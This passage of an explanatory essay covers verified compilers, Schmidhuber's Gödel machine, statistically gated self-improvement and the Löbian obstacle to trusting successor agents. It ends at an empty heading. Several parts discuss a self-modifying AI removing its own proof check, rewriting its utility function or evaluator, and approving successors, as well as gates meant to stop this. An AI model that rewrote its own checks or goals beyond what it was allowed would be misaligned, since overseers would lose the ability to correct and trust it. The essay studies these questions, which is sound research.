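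Their tool, Jitterbug, checks the compiler one BPF instruction at a time. It tries to prove that the machine instructions the compiler generates have the same effect as the BPF instruction, whatever values the program uses. If they do not, the tool produces a case in which the results differ. In a talk on the project, Nelson (2020) reports 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers in Linux. The team also wrote and verified a new compiler for 32-bit processors based on RISC-V, an open design that any company may use. Linux adopted the new compiler and the bug fixes.

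One of the bugs was in the compiler for 32-bit Arm processors. Shifting a number right by zero places should leave it unchanged, but Arm's right-shift instructions encode a shift of 32 as zero. The compiler copied the zero into the instruction, so the resulting program shifted the number by 32 places. A proof has to cover this case, but a tester might never try it because there is no reason to write a shift of zero.

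Nelson and colleagues conclude that one component of a large, unverified system can be verified. Jitterbug's results hold only if the rest of the kernel works as the proof assumes, including the check that determines which BPF programs are accepted.

More recent work has moved closer to the compilers in browsers. In *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023) reused an existing proof for the hardest part. Their prototype calls CompCert, a conventional compiler that had already been proved correct, while a program is running. Some parts of a just-in-time compiler, such as putting new code into memory and jumping to it, cannot be written in the proof assistant's language, so the researchers specified what those parts should do and reasoned from the specification.

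*Icarus* (Smith, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to write parts of a browser's just-in-time compiler so that a tool can verify them automatically. The tool analyses the compiler together with all the code it could generate, then translates the compiler into C++, the language browsers are written in. It proves that the generated code is safe, meaning that the code cannot break the rules that keep a web page out of the rest of the computer's memory, though it could still give wrong answers.

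### What a proof leaves to its specification

Proofs about software have traditionally taken experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs far cheaper and considered writing them one of the best uses for language models.

Making proofs take less work matters particularly for programs that change. A proof about one version may not apply to the next, so a program that often rewrites itself would need new proofs just as often, which would be infeasible if each took 20 person-years.

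Kleppmann points out that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense when writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, so they do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

But a checker only confirms that a proof supports its stated conclusion. Someone still has to decide what to prove, and Kleppmann expects writing that specification to become the hard part. Suppose someone proves that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers far more inputs than anyone could test. It does not cover longer inputs or programs with several threads, and the library could still calculate wrong results without crashing.

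A specification also includes a description of the machine. Simner and colleagues noted that the proofs about seL4 and several similar systems did not account for how real processors handle several cores at once, and used at best a simplified model of the hardware beneath an operating system. The simplification makes little difference for most programs, but self-modifying programs depend on the details it leaves out. If the specification describes a machine without caches, a checker will accept a proof that the toy program halts with 24, even though the program may halt with 15 on an Arm processor.

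## How would a program work that rewrites itself only after a proof?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, designed such a program in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It would write the changes and decide what to prove about them itself, whereas people did both for the verified compilers. Schmidhuber took the name from Gödel's statements about their own provability, because the machine proves theorems about its own program.

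### A solver and a proof searcher

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the useful work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any program, however poor. The searcher looks for improvements to the whole system, including itself. The machine's life consists of T time steps, and a utility function measures how well the rest of that life is likely to go. In Schmidhuber's main version, the utility at time t is the total reward that the machine can expect from then until the end:

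> u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment and r(t) is the reward at time t. E is the average over the ways the environment might behave, weighted by their probabilities. Speed matters because a slow program collects fewer rewards before time T.

To prove anything about future rewards, the searcher needs a formal theory of its own situation. The initial program contains axioms that describe what each hardware instruction does, what is known about the environment, which events bring rewards or penalties, and the utility function. One axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability theory, and the exact contents of memory at the first step, including the initial program. A program can contain a description of itself without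 circularity for the same reason that a quine can print its own code.

Trying every proof in order of length would take too long, so the searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A proof technique can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but it has no instruction for adding a line that doesn't follow. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn what it does.

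The search gives shorter techniques more time. Longer techniques have lower probabilities, and in phase i, a technique with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. In phase 10, for example, a technique with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step. The next phase doubles these numbers of steps and adds techniques half as probable.

### The target theorem

A proof technique also writes the proposed rewrite, a program that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. It then tries to prove the target theorem:

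> u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t₁ | a time step in the near future, when the switch would happen |
| s(t₁) | the machine's complete state at that time, including its program |
| Env(t₁) | the state of the environment at that time |
| switchbit | a bit that starts at 0; setting it to 1 means running *switchprog* |
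| s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) | the same state, but with the bit set to 1 |
| u[…] | the expected reward from then until the end of the machine's life |

In words, running *switchprog* at time t₁ leads to more expected reward than not running it. If the bit stays at 0, the searcher keeps running, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later.

When the proof is complete, an instruction called *check* confirms that the last line has the right form and that t₁ has not yet arrived. It then sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and starts *switchprog*. The initial program has no other way to set the bit or start the rewrite. The theorem has to specify a time because checking takes time, and a rewrite that is worthwhile now may not be later.

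### A rewrite that saves time

Suppose a machine runs for 10,000 steps and earns one point for each task it finishes. Its solver needs 20 steps per task, but the searcher uses every other step, so the machine finishes a task every 40 steps. The searcher then writes a *switchprog* that takes 100 steps to run and installs a program that finishes a task every 10 steps. The axioms imply that no program on this hardware can be faster, so the new program has no searcher. They also imply that any rewrite takes 100 steps and that the searcher would need at least 400 more steps to prove the value of a different rewrite.

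Let t₁ be 2,000, which leaves 8,000 steps. If the machine switches, it spends 100 steps on the rewrite and finishes 790 tasks in the remaining 7,900. If it continues searching, it can finish at most 760 tasks, with 10 in 400 steps of the old program and 750 in 7,500 steps at full speed, after spending 100 steps on another rewrite. Since 790 is greater than 760, the target theorem is true. The searcher doesn't need to calculate either number, because it only has to prove which is larger.

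The time the machine spends looking for the proof also affects how well it does over its whole life:

| | Tasks before the switch | Tasks after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at step 2,000 | 50 | 790 | 840 |
| Switch at step 8,000 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Searcher never finds a proof | 250 | – | 250 |
| Original solver with no searcher | 500 | – | 500 |

A machine that switches at step 8,000 does worse than the original solver would have done alone. Switching is still the right choice then, because the search time cannot be recovered and switching yields 190 more tasks, while waiting longer would yield at most 160. By step 9,900 the rewrite would use up all the remaining time, so the target theorem would be false.

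### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because the machine can either switch or keep searching, and keeping searching includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If one of these were worth waiting for, the machine could not have proved the target theorem.

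This protects the machine from taking a small gain now that rules out a larger one later, a common weakness of systems that take any improvement they find. But "globally optimal" here means optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the searcher. A much better program does not count as an alternative if this searcher would never find it. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

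A successor might later make a destructive change. Schmidhuber answers that the proof of the first rewrite must already account for all its consequences, including later rewrites. He therefore sees no need for a separate level of proofs about how the machine improves its method of self-improvement. But the first proof is hard to give when the successor also acts on proofs, because there are limits on how far a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

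### No protected software

A Gödel machine may change its solver, the order in which its searcher tries proof techniques, or how the two share time. It may add proved theorems to its axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them again. It can change its utility function if it proves that the change is an improvement according to the current one. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that will run for a hundred years and proves that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

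The machine can also change the requirement for a proof, because the *check* instruction is ordinary code in the initial program. A rewrite can remove this instruction if the machine first proves that doing so increases utility. The successor then follows whatever rules the rewrite gave it. A rewrite cannot change the hardware, including its clock and the part of memory reserved for inputs.

Schmidhuber contrasts this with earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, in which the proof searcher cannot change. Hutter's methods are as fast as possible if one ignores constant factors and fixed delays, but Schmidhuber says the constant slowdowns are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could remove such a slowdown if it could prove that doing so would be worthwhile. Some of these proofs might be easy because, for example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines would almost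 certainly be worth the moment it takes to install the faster code.

A Gödel machine can compute only what an ordinary computer can. As Schmidhuber explains on the website Serious Science, any ordinary computer can become a Gödel machine by loading the right software.

### Objections

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore them, and adds that "humans cannot do much either." This comparison is too generous to the machine, because people adopt most improvements after trying them out, without proving anything. A Gödel machine can also learn from trials, but it can't act on the results until it has used them to prove a theorem. Schmidhuber gives a stronger reply to worries about Rice's theorem, which is that the theorem concerns programs that must handle infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of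 events in its lifetime.

The axioms may also be wrong. To the objection that formal proof doesn't suit an uncertain world, Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory and allow for many possible environments. This handles uncertainty that the designers know about, but not mistakes in the axioms. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the new program in the example actually takes 50 steps per task, rather than the 10 derived from the axioms, because the hardware axioms leave out the caches. The proof would still follow from the axioms, so the machine would switch to a slower program and delete the searcher that might have found a way to reverse the change.

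Hardware faults raise a similar problem, because a single wrong bit could corrupt a proof or the code that checks it. Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware as probabilistic too, so that every theorem is true only with some probability. He thinks this may be the most realistic version of the design, since all physical hardware makes errors.

The most serious practical difficulty is how long the search could take. If some proof technique can find the proof, the searcher will find it within a constant multiple of the time that technique needs, but the multiple may be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a technique twenty instructions long has a probability of one in 10²⁰, so the search could take around 10²⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is more than 3,000 years. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can speed up its own searcher, and that its designers can supply useful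 theorems as extra axioms. But the slow searcher still has to find the proof that justifies the first speed-up.

Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, writes that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine could solve general AI, building one must be just as hard. Schmidhuber did specify a searcher that works given enough time, so the unsolved part is making it fast.

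### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, set out to build a working Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), he and Schmidhuber identify several problems with the original design. Adding up rewards over future time steps is awkward to program. The target theorem mentions the switchbit but not the rewrite it starts. The 2003 paper also does not make clear how the machine's state represents the environment, the rewards and the machine's lifetime.

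They solve these problems with continuations. A continuation is a description of what a program will do next, as far as anyone can tell in advance. The new target theorem compares two of them from the same state s:

> u(s, *wait until time t, then run switchprog*) > u(s, *carry on as usual*)

Both sides of the comparison use the utility function of the machine making the decision. If the machine took the function from the state it was evaluating, a rewrite could be accepted because it installed a function that gave it a high score.

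The searcher can look for a proof in two ways. It can propose a rewrite and, on a copy of the machine's state, run the program with and without it until it can show which is better or runs out of time. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms and check each one against the target theorems. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber consider it harmless to add a searcher to an existing program, because a computer twice as fast makes up for the time the searcher uses. In the example above, faster hardware would bring the machine that never finds a proof back up to 500 tasks. They also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will turn itself into a "poor" program.

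Steunebrink described his progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the theory of safe AI. He had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, variables and plans for what to do next. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and lets the program examine itself between blocks, about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. It replaces 3-Lisp's endless tower of interpreters with a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, which Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow". A program can cripple itself in Sleight but cannot crash the software underneath.

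The Gödel machine was still unfinished. Steunebrink was working on giving it a formal description of the system it ran on. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are normally used to reason about things that don't change, and here they would have to reason about running code that included the prover. He told MIRI that he was not very optimistic about starting up a Gödel machine and just waiting for it to improve. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, with regular tests and corrections.

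### Confidence instead of proof

More recent systems named after Gödel don't require proofs. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems now rely on statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving them, the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates which line of descendants will do best in the long run, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the tests evolve along with the agents. Proofs about utility also don't settle whether a system that has modified itself will do as well on new cases as on the ones it learned from, a question raised in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025).

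*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which is meant to provide a guarantee without requiring a proof. One component proposes a change, and another runs the old and new versions under matched conditions. A gate then accepts the change only if the evidence for it is strong enough. The designers choose an error budget, δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a harmful change, and divide it among the rounds of testing.

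One version of the gate uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If all the differences between the two versions lie between a and b, the gate accepts a change after n comparisons when:

> average gain − (b − a) × √( ln(1/δₜ) / 2n ) > 0

Here δₜ is the part of the budget assigned to that round. Suppose a 10% budget is split equally over ten rounds, so each round gets 1%. Suppose also that the differences lie between −1 and 1 and the average gain is 0.1. The amount to subtract is about 0.30 with 100 comparisons, so the gate rejects the change, but it falls to about 0.096 with 1,000 comparisons, so the gate accepts. The chance of a wrong acceptance is at most 1% in each round, so the chance of at least one in ten rounds is at most 10%.

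The first version of the paper reported that the gate had certified a gain of 5.51 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard test of image recognition. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues say that this figure came from a different baseline. The gain in the matched comparison was 1.538 points, and they no longer count it as certified.

The revision describes a new experiment in which an image classifier's training was changed twice. The first change added 11.9 points in a comparison on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked slightly better in development, but in the comparison only the new version was right on 401 images and only the old version was right on 405, so the gate rejected it for too little evidence of improvement. This was not evidence of harm, and the rejected version scored 0.04 points higher than the old one in a final check on other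 images.

This caution requires much more testing. In 2,000 simulated runs, adopting any change that looked good in a brief trial let in at least one harmful change 76.5% of the time. The Statistical Gödel Machine let in none but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that tested each change thoroughly, without an overall error budget, also let in none and needed fewer evaluations than the machine. The budget can also cause the machine to miss real improvements. In one calculation, a small but real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing a test that could use the whole 5% budget, but only a 4.6% chance if it was the tenth change tested.

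Statistical confidence provides less than a proof would. The gate compares a change only with the current version, whereas the target theorem also compares it with every rewrite the searcher might find by waiting. The guarantee also requires a fixed evaluator, so the system must not be able to rewrite its own gate, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite *check*. Wu and colleagues prove a further limit for gates that give each change a fresh test and divide a finite error budget among the tests. If the strength of the evidence from any one test is capped, such a gate will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually, even if the system keeps proposing good ones.

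## Why can a system not simply trust a successor that reasons as it does?

Before a Gödel machine installs a successor, it has to prove that the successor's later rewrites will not spoil the gain. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) and Löb's theorem (1955) make this hard to prove, even if the successor uses the same axioms and standard of proof. The proof might seem easy in that case, because the original machine could have proved anything that the successor proves, and it already acts on its own proofs.

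### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Gödel's coding turns "T has a proof of P" into a statement about numbers, written □P, so T can prove things about its own proofs. The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, ⊢ means "proves", and ⊬ means "does not prove". T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ states that T is consistent.

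Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

> If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

A stronger theory may be able to prove that a weaker one is consistent. For example, the usual axioms of set theory prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but can't prove their own consistency.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb answered a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. His theorem concerns statements of the form □P → P, "if T proves P, then P is true":

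> If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can also prove P. Gödel's theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is another way of saying that T does not prove 0 = 1.

The result is strange because □P → P looks harmless. Anyone who accepts T's axioms as true will accept it for every P, even when P is false. For example, if T is consistent, it has no proof that 7 is even, so the statement "if T proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even" is true, but T cannot prove that statement.

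The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about □:

- **Recording:** if T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a finished proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- **Combining:** T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- **Inner recording:** T proves □A → □□A, which is the recording fact stated inside T.

The proof also needs a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then P". Gödel's coding lets us write L, much as the recursion theorem lets a program use its own text. Now suppose T proves □P → P.

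| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | the meaning of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | recording, from step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | combining, from step 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | combining, from step 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | inner recording |
| 6 | □L → □P | steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | step 6 and the assumption that □P → P |
| 8 | L | steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | recording, from step 8 |
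| 10 | P | steps 7 and 9 |

The argument does not depend on the content of P, so a theory that proved □P → P for every P would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

### A parent, a successor and a sluice gate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted a design whose agents would approve successors of the same design, so that the pattern would repeat like tiles on a floor.

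The parent has to trust its successor without predicting everything it will do. A parent that could predict all of it would hardly need a successor. In *understanding trust*, a funding proposal for 2025, former MIRI researcher Abram Demski compares this to chess, where people can be confident that a modern program will win even though they cannot predict its moves.

Suppose a parent program controls a dam. It takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action will keep the valley dry. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The successor will make one decision, which is whether to open a sluice gate. Let O be "the successor opens the gate" and S be "the valley stays dry". The parent would like to reason as follows:

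1. If the successor leaves the gate shut, S. (The parent has already proved this.)
2. If the successor opens the gate, it has found a proof in T that opening it is safe: O → □(O → S). (This follows from the successor's code.)
3. If T proves that opening the gate is safe, then opening it is safe: □(O → S) → (O → S).
4. So if the successor opens the gate, S. (This follows from steps 2 and 3.)
5. So S, whatever the successor does.

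Step 3 has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves O → S, so the parent would have to find its own proof that opening the gate is safe. The purpose of building a faster successor was to avoid that work. If the successor were to make a thousand decisions, the parent would need a proof for each one in advance.

A person who trusts T can see that the successor is safe. If T proves that opening the gate is safe, then it is safe, and if T has no such proof, the successor will leave the gate shut. The parent cannot use this argument, because T can never prove that a statement has no proof in T. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so proving that even one statement has no proof in T would prove that T is consistent.

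The parent therefore rejects a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when the successor is the same program, since the parent cannot approve its own future decisions on these grounds either.

This difficulty does not arise in T for a single finished proof, because the parent can check it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved a theorem, the machine can infer only that a proof exists. To accept the theorem, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although the result of the check is never in doubt. At the dam, the successor could propose opening the gate, and the parent could check the proof and open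 the gate itself, but the parent would then have to stay in charge.

### How far this affects the Gödel machine

The obstacle affects a Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the successor will find later. In the earlier example, the rewrite deleted the proof searcher, and the axioms limited what the old searcher could achieve. The machine could therefore justify the switch without assuming that any future proofs would be correct.

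Suppose instead that the rewrite keeps the searcher but makes it twice as fast. Most of the benefit would come from later rewrites, each of which the successor will make only after proving it worthwhile. To count that benefit, the machine has to infer that a rewrite is worthwhile from the fact that the successor will have proved it, which is step 3 again. The machine might still justify the change in another way, for example if it also included a faster solver whose gains would outweigh any possible harm.

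Schmidhuber was right that the proof of the first rewrite must cover all later rewrites, but Löb's theorem gives us reason to expect the machine often won't have such a proof. His optimality theorem is unaffected, because people prove it about the machine from outside.

The machine's limited lifetime helps in principle, because for any fixed length, a consistent T can prove that none of its proofs up to that length ends in 0 = 1 by checking each one. But checking them all would take far longer than the machine has.

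### Successors with weaker theories

A parent can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can complete the argument about the sluice gate if its successor uses T₂, because T₃ contains step 3 for proofs in T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor with arithmetic as strong as its own.

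Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only delays reaching the bottom of the sequence. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) trace this kind of sequence to Turing, who studied it in 1939 and extended it beyond all the finite stages. Starting from one of his infinite stages doesn't help, because any descent from there still reaches the bottom after finitely many steps.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that each successor can prove only some of the statements its parent could prove. Under this plan, each rewrite would leave the AI less able to reason, although rewriting is supposed to improve it.

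### Counting down from an unspecified number

Parametric polymorphism avoids the loss by adding a symbol K to the theory. K stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. For every statement P(K), the theory has a new axiom:

> If K > 0 and this theory proves P(K), then P(K − 1) is true.

At the dam, both agents now act only on proofs that the valley will stay dry for K days. Suppose the handover takes a day, and the parent can prove directly that the valley will stay dry that day. From the next day, the successor acts only if it has a proof of safety for another K days. If K is above zero, the parent may infer safety for K − 1 of those days, which together with the handover day makes the K days its rule requires. If K is zero, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, in the same theory.

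Löb's theorem does not make this theory inconsistent, because the theory can't prove that K > 0. Adding K > 0 as an axiom would let the theory prove □P → P for every P that does not mention K, which would make it inconsistent.

If ordinary arithmetic is true, the axioms are true for every actual value of K. When K is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when K is 4, then anything the theory proves about K is true of 4, so they are also true when K is 5. A person reasoning outside the theory can conclude that the valley will stay dry for any number of days. The agents can prove only that it will stay dry for K days, and they have no information about how large K is. The method also requires a goal that can be divided into time steps.

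Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions for an endless line of agents clever but "nonstandard" in flavor. He thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

### An implementation in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this idea in HOL4, a proof assistant that uses higher-order logic (HOL). They started with a formal copy of HOL inside HOL. Earlier work had proved that anything the inner logic proves is true in every model, meaning every collection of objects that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that build one model and prove that a given statement means the same inside it as outside. The outer logic can then go from "the inner logic proves P" to "P is true in this model" and from there to P.

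To do this, the outer logic needs an extra assumption, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by uniting a smaller number of smaller sets. The inner logic cannot use the assumption, so it is weaker than the outer one, just as each successor's theory in the descending sequence is weaker than its predecessor's.

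One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One safe rule is to require a proof that the new version protects the file and to check that the replacement mechanism has not changed. People then have to verify the proof checker only once. The problem is harder if an update may also change the replacement mechanism.

For that case, they use a technique called model polymorphism, which counts updates. Let "Safe t v" mean that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The current version accepts v only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then Safe t v. If there are t + 1 such cardinals, the extra one lets the current version infer Safe t v from the existence of the proof. Installing v uses one update, so the current version is safe for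 t + 1 updates. The new version can require the same kind of proof for its own successor, because each additional update corresponds to one additional cardinal.

We still have to assume that there are enough cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists commonly use. Most mathematicians who work with such assumptions expect them to be consistent, but nobody can prove that they are from the ordinary axioms.

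The project produced the logical machinery and left the self-modifying system for later. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the work, Fallenstein warns that studying only the theory can give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. Earlier theoretical work had not made the most important difficulty obvious. It came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem cover many types of object. The next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL.

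Milawa, the proof checker mentioned earlier, can already replace itself with a new checker. It requires a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof has to show only what the two checkers can prove, not that their theorems are true. The same requirement means that a new checker can shorten proofs but can't add any theorems.

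### Acting on "assertible" statements

An agent could also change its rule for acting. Weaver first considers a machine for which "T proves P" permits any action that P would permit. The machine could then act on its assistant's reports without checking the proofs, or act on a short proof that some astronomically long proof exists.

But this rule misses cases where action seems just as justified. Let P(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that, for every n, it has a proof of P(n). If n is not the code of such a proof, T can verify this by calculation. If it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). But T can't prove "P(n) for every n", because that is equivalent to T's own consistency. A machine that needs a proof of "P(n) for every n" before it acts would have to do nothing, even after proving that each case has a proof.

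Deleting "T proves" from sentences can turn a true sentence into a false one. Arithmetic proves "if arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1", which is a form of Gödel's theorem. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds the word "assertible" to the theory, for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The theory may infer from P that P is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring P from "P is assertible". It also cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Under these rules, the theory can prove without contradiction that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. The machine may take any action for which the required statement is assertible, which covers the case of P(n).

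People have to make the step from assertible to true themselves, because the theory does not include it. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough, because adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic gives a consistent theory whose extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

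The new rule lets a machine act on a theorem from an assistant. Letting a successor act by itself is harder, because the parent has to approve all the successor's future judgments at once. Weaver therefore gives each agent a number, κ₁ for the first, κ₂ for the second and so on, with each number one more than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, that is, assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second needs only κ₂ layers, one fewer, because the parent adds a layer by relying on the second agent's proofs. No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, so the κs have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

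### Probability in place of proof

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, drops the demand for certainty. A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it day by day as a theorem prover supplies new theorems. Each probability can be thought of as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader who can calculate bets in a reasonable time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

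From this condition the researchers derived a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability of statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly:

> Pₙ( φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p ) ≥ p, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows

On day 1,000, the inductor should give an unproved conjecture a probability of about 90% or more, conditional on its probability for that conjecture being above 90% on day 1,000,000. If it kept giving lower conditional probabilities, a trader could buy tickets early and sell them later at the higher price.

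Löb's theorem rules out a proof that the system's reasoning is generally reliable, and a logical inductor can only assign probabilities. Its probability that the underlying theory is consistent never reaches 1, even in the limit. But it becomes arbitrarily confident that the theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some fast-growing bound, such as 2ⁿ symbols on day n.

The theorem describes the long run and gives no date by which the error will be small. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. More importantly, the later version in the theorem is the same algorithm after more days of calculation, but a self-modifying program may install a different one. The theorem also concerns beliefs, and an agent needs a rule for choosing actions as well. According to *understanding trust*, researchers have only a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction.

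*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates quantities from rough arguments rather than proofs. If such a program trusted itself, it would raise its estimate on learning that a good argument for a large value exists, even before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but the paper adds that nobody yet understands how the program would work well enough to investigate the question properly.

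### Work since 2024

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asks which assumption an agent could do without. He reads □P as "the agent believes P" or "the agent knows P". The inner recording fact then becomes positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. The standard logics of belief also assume that beliefs are consistent. If these logics allow sentences like L, Löb's theorem leads to a contradiction.

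Ahrenbach offers two logics without positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. The proof of Löb's theorem then fails at step 5. Dropping positive introspection may suit a person, who can hold a belief without having noticed it. It does not help an agent that acts on proofs in T, because the inner recording fact is provable in T by ordinary arithmetic and so cannot be dropped. Ahrenbach does not model successors.

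He also mentions research that uses Löb's theorem. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do, so the statement "both cooperate" meets the theorem's condition. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so they cooperate. The trust is self-fulfilling because a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation, whereas a proof that the valley will stay dry does not affect the river.

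In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan that looked best under its original probabilities, whatever it observes later. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem shows that such an agent never strictly prefers changing itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. The theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its information, which removes much of the original difficulty. *understanding trust* criticizes an earlier result of this kind on the grounds that trusting a process is trivial if one already knows what it will do.

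*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the assumption by letting the agent estimate values and learn from its mistakes. Errors at different steps of the proof then add up to a limit on how much better self-modification can look. The average of this limit over time falls to zero under further conditions on how the agent's choices in different situations relate to each other. That average can fall to zero even if the agent keeps making mistakes, for example by misjudging a rewrite on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single bad rewrite might be impossible to undo.

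Few people work on these questions. MIRI has closed the program that once led the research. In *understanding trust*, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else continuing it, apart from students he planned to take on. He called the results "very theoretical" and said they had a long way to go before they could yield concrete, non-obvious advice. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites the work on tiling but treats it as an open question how such requirements would survive when systems based on language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

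### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

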